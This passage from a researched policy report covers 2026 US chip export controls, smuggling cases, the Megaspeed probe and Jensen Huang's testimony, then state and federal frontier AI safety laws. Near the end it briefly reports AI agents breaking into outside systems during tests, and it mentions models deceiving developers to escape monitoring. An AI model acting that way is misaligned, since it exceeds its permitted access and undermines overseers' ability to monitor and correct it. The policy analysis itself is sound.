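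The Senate Armed Services Committee included this version in its defence bill in July 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the committee and the full House had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. The chip provisions still needed the consent of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. On 3 December, the day of Huang's Senate appearance, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the final defence package, the most important being the AI OVERWATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, describes his approval as the last the measures needed before going into the package.

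In early December 2026, neither chamber had voted on that package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have no choice but to bargain. If the provision becomes law, it will leave the administration's policy on Blackwell chips unchanged but remove the option of trading them away. An 18-month ban enacted in December 2026 would expire around June 2028, about seven months before President Trump's term ends.

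## Enforcement, smuggling and the effect on Chinese AI

A statute would make the chip limits harder to repeal, but the government would still have to enforce them. BIS has fewer than 600 staff to police exports in every industry. Its budget was $191 million in each of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, and Congress approved $235 million. According to a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, one BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, although many smuggling routes to China ran through that region.

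The law allows heavy penalties. Anyone who deliberately breaks the export regulations can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also fine a company about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and it doesn't have to prove intent.

### Penalties and prosecutions

Three of the largest corporate penalties were for breaking rules that predate the chip thresholds of October 2022. In April 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives in breach of the 2020 foreign direct product rule. BIS called this the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over its sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, with criminal and civil penalties of more than $140 million. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about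 $252 million for sending equipment through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had been on the Entity List since 2020.

BIS can evidently punish large American companies, but slowly. Cadence's unlawful sales began about ten years before its plea.

The cases over smuggled AI chips are newer and mostly criminal. The main ones that prosecutors have announced are:

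| Case | Goods | Sum in the case | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers in California | H100s and other Nvidia chips, sent through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Group in Florida and other states | 400 A100s shipped, H100s and H200s attempted | $3.9 million received from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
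| People linked to Super Micro Computer, New York | Servers containing Nvidia chips | About $2.5 billion in purchases by the alleged intermediary | Three people charged, March 2026 |

The New York case is by far the largest. Prosecutors allege that three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that sent many of them on to China, with at least $510 million worth going there within a few weeks in spring 2025. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

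Prosecutors made the Texas case public on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The defendants had smuggled the same chip. Shipping H200s there without a licence is still illegal, but prosecutors have a harder time persuading a judge that the offence gravely endangered the country when the government plans to license the chip's sale.

In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The statement also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, across all export cases, but gave no sums. Seagate's settlement under Biden was $300 million, so an eighteen-fold rise in total penalties would mean at least $5.4 billion under Trump.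 Cadence and Applied Materials together paid less than $400 million, so the claim probably rests on a narrower comparison.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. In the CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They inferred these figures from scattered evidence, including press investigations and resellers' offers, and the range is wide because outsiders can see little of the trade.

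At the H100's release price of about $34,000, 140,000 chips would have cost $4.8 billion and 10,000 would have cost $340 million. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. That pace would come to about $4 billion a year, but it would represent fewer chips than the same amount spent on H100s, because many of the chips were newer and more expensive. The lowest estimates look too low because, if the New York charges are accurate, one group moved more in a few weeks of 2025 than the bottom of the CNAS range implies for all of 2024.

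Licensed sales could soon matter more than smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) links to the outlet's report that the US has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to US records. Approval doesn't guarantee delivery, as Nvidia found when Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20. But delivering even a fifth of those chips would exceed the CNAS median estimate for a year of smuggling.

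### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the scandal over Huang, is a cloud provider that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for use in Southeast Asia. It denies diverting any of them to China. The case is the most prominent test of the controls so far, and no charges had been made public by early December 2026.

The following facts are undisputed. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

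Selling to Megaspeed was not illegal in itself, because the licence requirement for Southeast Asian countries and the general limit on renting to Chinese customers came only in November 2026. Investigators would have to show something more, such as chips physically going to China or Megaspeed having a Chinese parent. Megaspeed separated from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023. If 7Road or another Chinese company had controlled it when the chips were sold, the sales would have needed licences under the November 2023 headquarters rule.

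#### Evidence of missing chips

Much of the suspicion comes from chips that investigators and reporters could not find. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based partly on Malaysian trade records, which show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments. That month's imports were worth more than three times BIS's annual budget.

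Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through server makers by 50,000 when it reported them to American officials. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inspections had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

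Indonesian police searched the premises of a Megaspeed subsidiary for AI chips earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). They found no chips, but they did find server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked. The account comes from one senior Indonesian official, who spoke anonymously. He alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and said investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet.

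None of this proves diversion. Trade records don't show where chips went after entering a country, and chips missing from a rack could be in a warehouse. Reuters found that the Indonesian subsidiary had imported H100s between 2024 and 2026, but said the shipments alone did not establish a violation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the census located the chips, that would be strong evidence in the company's favour.

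The public evidence for the espionage allegation is weaker still. American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage and, as of February 2026, lacked sufficient evidence that she had committed any domestic offence. But *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) described the Singaporean and American investigations into the company as continuing in late November. *What is Megaspeed* (Ng, 2026) described the suspicion as one of false declarations linked to server purchases.

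#### The handling of the case in Washington

A separate allegation, reported by the New York Times and relayed in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), is that the Commerce Department stopped investigating Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. According to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources say that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". A transfer to criminal prosecutors can be a sign that a case is serious, so the timing alone does not show that Nvidia got the investigation stopped.

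The Entity List was a simpler tool, but BIS did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to it until 23 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began and two weeks after the scandal broke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained publicly about the delay. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not say that any diversion had occurred. BIS will review applications for licences to supply the seven companies with a presumption of denial.

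A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), suggests a reason for the delay unrelated to Nvidia. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025 because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. It had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. So the trade truce limited enforcement as well as the rules themselves.

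Malaysia helped quickly once BIS acted, advising every data-centre operator in the country not to host or serve the seven US-blacklisted firms (Faisal 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*).

### What Congress heard in December 2026

Two House committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang under oath for more than 11 hours on 1 December. His prepared statement, quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), said he believed that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never sold restricted chips thinking that the buyer was passing them to China or would do so. It also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

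This defence depends on what Nvidia believed, but a seller can also be liable if it deliberately avoided learning the facts, so it matters what Nvidia checked. The Republican majority's summary of Jensen Huang's interview is damaging on that point. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. He said Teter was responsible for export compliance. The committees planned to interview Teter the next day.

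Huang also moved away from his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the Republican summary, he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks, while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The committees published the full transcript on 4 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

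Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was taking place. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said to Tim Scott, the chairman (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after server makers had built the chips into computers and sold them. Asked about cloud companies' customers, he replied that they were not his customers, and that knowing the end users was "a real problem". He said Nvidia had software to help locate its chips, but that some customers and countries might refuse it. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

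The senators were almost unanimous about China but more divided about AI in general. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott calling the subject a rare case of bipartisanship. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, supported aggressive limits on AI development but said that even people who disagreed with her about AI regulation did not want the Chinese military using American technology. Her remark is direct evidence that a rule aimed at China can attract support that a general AI rule cannot, although a senator at a hearing on smuggling has a strong incentive to stress that agreement.

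Congress is now also investigating the Commerce Department. Nvidia says that when it stopped selling to Megaspeed, the company was not on the Entity List or the subject of an is-informed letter. Gioino noted that if Washington suspected Megaspeed from 2024 but never formally told Nvidia to stop, this would help Huang's defence and make Commerce Secretary Lutnick's position harder. Scott has demanded a list of every is-informed letter BIS has issued since January 2025, and his committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

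### China's computing power and Huawei's chips

Even with smuggling, China has far less AI computing power than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. The researchers compiled about 500 systems from public reports, which they thought covered only 10% to 20% of global capacity. Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, so China's true share could be higher. The figures also count machines by location, so they leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

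Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because they measure different things. In June 2025, Kessler forecast to Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The market research firm IDC later estimated that suppliers delivered about 812,000 Huawei cards in 2025, Reuters reported in 2026. That count includes weaker cards and some that Huawei may have built from stock. Estimates can also differ because some analysts count dies and others count finished chips, and Huawei's 910C contains two dies.

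Huawei's output in 2025 is a poor guide to what China can make without foreign plants, because much of the stock was made abroad. TSMC made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei after an intermediary ordered them. BIS wrote its January 2025 foundry rule to prevent this kind of deception. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the affair.

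SMIC can produce Huawei's processors, but without extreme ultraviolet machines it must pass each wafer through older equipment more times, which raises costs and lowers the share of chips that work. The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit production more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that Huawei was using up foreign memory bought before the December 2024 controls. It expected CXMT to make enough memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. Huawei has since announced chips with memory of its own design, so it may be able to make more processors than this forecast implies.

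Chip counts also overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations multiplied the performance in Huawei's published plans by estimates of its production. He concluded in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power was about 5% of Nvidia's that year and would fall to about 2% in 2027, because Huawei's output was growing more slowly than Nvidia's.

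### Chinese developers and the model gap

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American labs could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his team used most of its computing power to serve customers. In December 2025 DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training computation. Tencent spent less than planned in 2025 and cited the supply of AI chips.

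Developers have some reason to exaggerate a chip shortage, since it gives them an excuse for a weaker model. But these statements are consistent with one another, and Tencent made its statement to investors, whom it would be risky to mislead.

The gap between the models is smaller than the gap in computing power. EconoTimes reports that senators, in a letter of 12 November 2026, cited estimates that China's frontier AI trails America's by six to nine months, but it doesn't say how those estimates were made. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match each new American high. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14.

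By contrast, Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* found that the gap between the best American and Chinese chatbots in blind votes by users shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. People asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that appears on hard tests. Both methods also cover only models that outsiders can use.

### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of the controls argue that China has plenty of engineers, money and electricity, so the shortage of chips probably accounts for much of its lag. They say that without the rules, Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia's best chips in bulk, and the gap would be smaller or gone. Chinese developers' complaints support this, and so does the smuggling, because buyers would not pay extra and risk losing their money if domestic chips were good enough.

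Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy from Huawei. According to IDC, Chinese suppliers had about 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to 50% over four years, and in October that its share for advanced chips was effectively zero. He has an interest in the argument, but Nvidia did lose sales. In the critics' view, the United States helped create a competitor and gave up revenue that pays for research.

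Research on the cost to suppliers supports part of the criticism. Economists led by Matteo Crosignani, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under new export controls. In the days around each announcement, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than overall market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers later had lower revenue and employment, and the economists found little sign that they had replaced the lost customers. The study covers many kinds of export control, not just the chip rules, and the fall in share prices reflects the losses investors expected.

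In November 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, modelled a more extreme case in which American chip companies lost all their sales to China. It calculated that they would lose about $77 billion in the first year and cut research spending by almost a quarter. The existing controls are much narrower, so these figures are an upper bound on the damage, and they depend on the assumption that research spending follows sales.

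Both readings could be right over different periods. The controls could hold China back for some years while helping to build the domestic industry that eventually ends its dependence on foreign chips. The main disagreement is over how much of that industry China would have built without them. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019, so the growth in Chinese production since 2022 is not all due to the controls.

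Better evidence on a few points would help to separate the readings. If smuggled chips sell in China for far more than they do elsewhere, the controls are causing scarcity. A shrinking premium would suggest that domestic chips are becoming adequate. The critics' case becomes much stronger if Chinese developers start training their best models on Huawei's chips at a similar cost. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried training on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's. If Beijing weren't pressing companies to buy domestic chips, sales of licensed H200s would probably be the clearest test, because they would show which chips buyers prefer.

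The gap between American and Chinese models is, by itself, weak evidence of the controls' effect. A stable lag of seven months could mean that the controls kept Chinese developers from catching up, or that they made no difference. Chinese developers can also learn from published American research and train on the outputs of American models, neither of which requires many restricted chips.

### How far the controls bind in practice

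The controls clearly bind Nvidia's direct sales. The company redesigned its chips twice, wrote off billions of dollars of H20s and lost most of a large market, which would be hard to explain if it could safely have ignored the law. BIS was able to enforce the controls on direct sales with a small staff because there are few large sellers, they have a lot to lose, and their shareholders can see what they sell.

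The rules bind much less further down the supply chain, where a reseller can disappear and the original seller may not know who has the chips. There they raise the price and limit the quantity of chips for Chinese buyers, more like a tax than a ban. Whether BIS uses its powers can also depend on the state of trade talks. The companies that build frontier models in the United States are much more like Nvidia than like a reseller in Southeast Asia, so weak enforcement abroad is not a good reason to expect a safety rule for them to be unenforceable.

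## What happened to frontier safety rules

Frontier safety rules have stalled at the federal level, where Congress had passed none by early December 2026, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that place duties on frontier developers and penalise breaches. The executive branch imposed a binding reporting duty in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025. Since June 2026 it has asked companies for voluntary commitments, some of which go further than the old duty.

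These are the main measures, leaving aside the bills in Congress:

| Measure | Main duty or request | Maximum penalty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Report large training runs and safety test results | $10,000 fine and a year in prison | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
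| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar to SB 53 | Between $1 million and $3 million | Enacted |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Share new models with the government before release | None | Voluntary |
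| Accord of September 2026 | Monitor models, hire an outside auditor | None | Voluntary |

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department began demanding reports from developers in early 2024, and in September BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have told BIS whether it was training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's cybersecurity, who held the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

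Unlike the main chip controls, BIS's reporting rule was still only a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A final rule might have lasted longer, since BIS needed a second regulation to remove the AI diffusion rule. But BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule 18 months before removing it, so a final reporting rule might also have gone unenforced.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

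California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required much more than reporting. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

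If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The first objection resembles later criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a better argument for covering more models than for exempting the largest ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but both houses passed it by wide margins, so its failure is weak evidence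 that legislators will not vote for a strict rule.

Later state bills were less strict than SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because SB 1047 had been so controversial. The three bills it considered most significant, in California, New York and Michigan, would all have required large developers to publish their safety and security protocols.

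Newsom signed the California bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It applies most fully to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model
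- send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, brought the text close to SB 53 and cut the penalties by 90%. Illinois followed with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider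 consensus on this approach, even though the federal government actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

These laws are binding, but they leave the most important choices to the developer. If a company promises in its framework to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and then releases one without the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty for the broken promise. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the test, and no official can use the law to stop the release. The leading developers had published such frameworks before any law required them, so the main effect of SB 53 on these companies may be to make it harder for them to abandon or ignore their own policies.

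The penalties are small too. BIS could fine a company $200 million for an unlawful $100 million shipment of chips, whereas a developer that breaks SB 53 risks $1 million per violation, however much it earns from the model.

### The fight over state law

The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, which is called preemption. Since 2025, AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried several times to get Congress to preempt state AI rules, arguing that developers should not have to follow different rules in each state. Opponents reply that Congress has offered little to replace the state rules.

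In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate planned to pass the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. To get around that limit, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition states would have to meet to receive federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

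On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Supporters had spent the previous days negotiating a shorter moratorium. When that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, the vote showed that the idea could not pass on its own, even with Republicans controlling both chambers.

Supporters next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but that failed too. The version Congress passed in December 2025 dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

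President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also put some of the affected states' broadband funding at risk. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 came into force three weeks later.

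#### The drafts of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next attempt, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks under federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws.

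In some ways the federal version was stronger. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that it allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap them at $1 million to $3 million. A 30-day breach could therefore have cost $30 million under the federal draft, compared with $1 million under California's law. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a reportable incident was broader than the state definitions in some respects and narrower in others. It did not require actual harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

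The dispute was mostly about what states would lose. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. This objection applies even if the federal duties are strong, because a preempted state cannot respond to a danger Congress failed to foresee, and Congress had so far been much slower to act than California.

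Obernolte, Trahan and three of the draft's other backers introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would still override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws affected. The bill would preserve other state laws, including those protecting children. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

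In September, Senate negotiators, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, considered a similar exchange. Their bill would create a duty of care for developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In a letter to senators that month, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

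### From a hands-off policy to voluntary review

As late as March 2026, the White House was advising Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April changed the debate, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bullock writes that the administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to preempt state safety laws.

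On 2 June, President Trump issued an order asking developers to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. It also asked them to help choose "trusted partners" for early access, so that organisations running critical infrastructure could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Cameron (2026) notes in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier version. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's gave the government a chance to examine a model before release, but a company could decline. Separately from this voluntary review, the government used export law against Anthropic's models later that month.

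The pressure grew during the summer, when several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" early in September and signed a safety accord with industry leaders on the 29th. In between, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

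Six companies signed the accord, which accompanied Executive Order 14434: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, are not on the list. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and on 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on a timetable:

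| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, have independent directors check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They respond directly to the summer's incidents.

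The timetable makes it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but it doesn't make them binding. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the first date by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The companies will also write their own minimum standards. They write their own frameworks under SB 53 too, but California can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework.

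### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for binding federal rules. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
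| Sponsors | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democrat Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can stop a release | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| When duties apply | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Before each release | In the July version, safety frameworks due a year after enactment |
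| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

The choice of tester matters because testing a frontier model takes scarce expertise and access to company secrets. An independent organisation may be able to hire specialists faster than a government agency, but it may also go easy on a developer that pays it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included a licensing scheme to address this conflict of interest. To get a licence, an organisation would have had to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could have lost the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The scheme resembles Ball's proposed private certification, except that the largest developers could not opt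 out. The SAFE AI Act avoids the conflict by using government evaluators, who would test models before internal use as well as before release.

#### How the July version of FRONTIER would have worked

The July bill divided frontier developers, defined as those that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, into three tiers. A "large" developer also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, these thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion. Every frontier developer would have had to publish reports on its models and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have had to follow a published framework and pay for an annual audit, and very large ones would have needed continuous assessment by a licensed organisation.

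That organisation would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a standard that people could easily disagree about how to apply. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have had 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then have suspended the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days on a full written finding. The developer could have demanded a hearing, at which the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and then gone to court. A developer that ignored an order would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary penalty.

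The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model could eventually have fallen below the threshold as training became more efficient. But the bill counted computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would have covered some of the "reasoning" models that simpler thresholds miss.

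The revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte co-led the original and has discussed the new version with Trahan, but his name is not on it.

#### The SAFE AI Act's reach and its delay

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of development. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without people directing the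 work.
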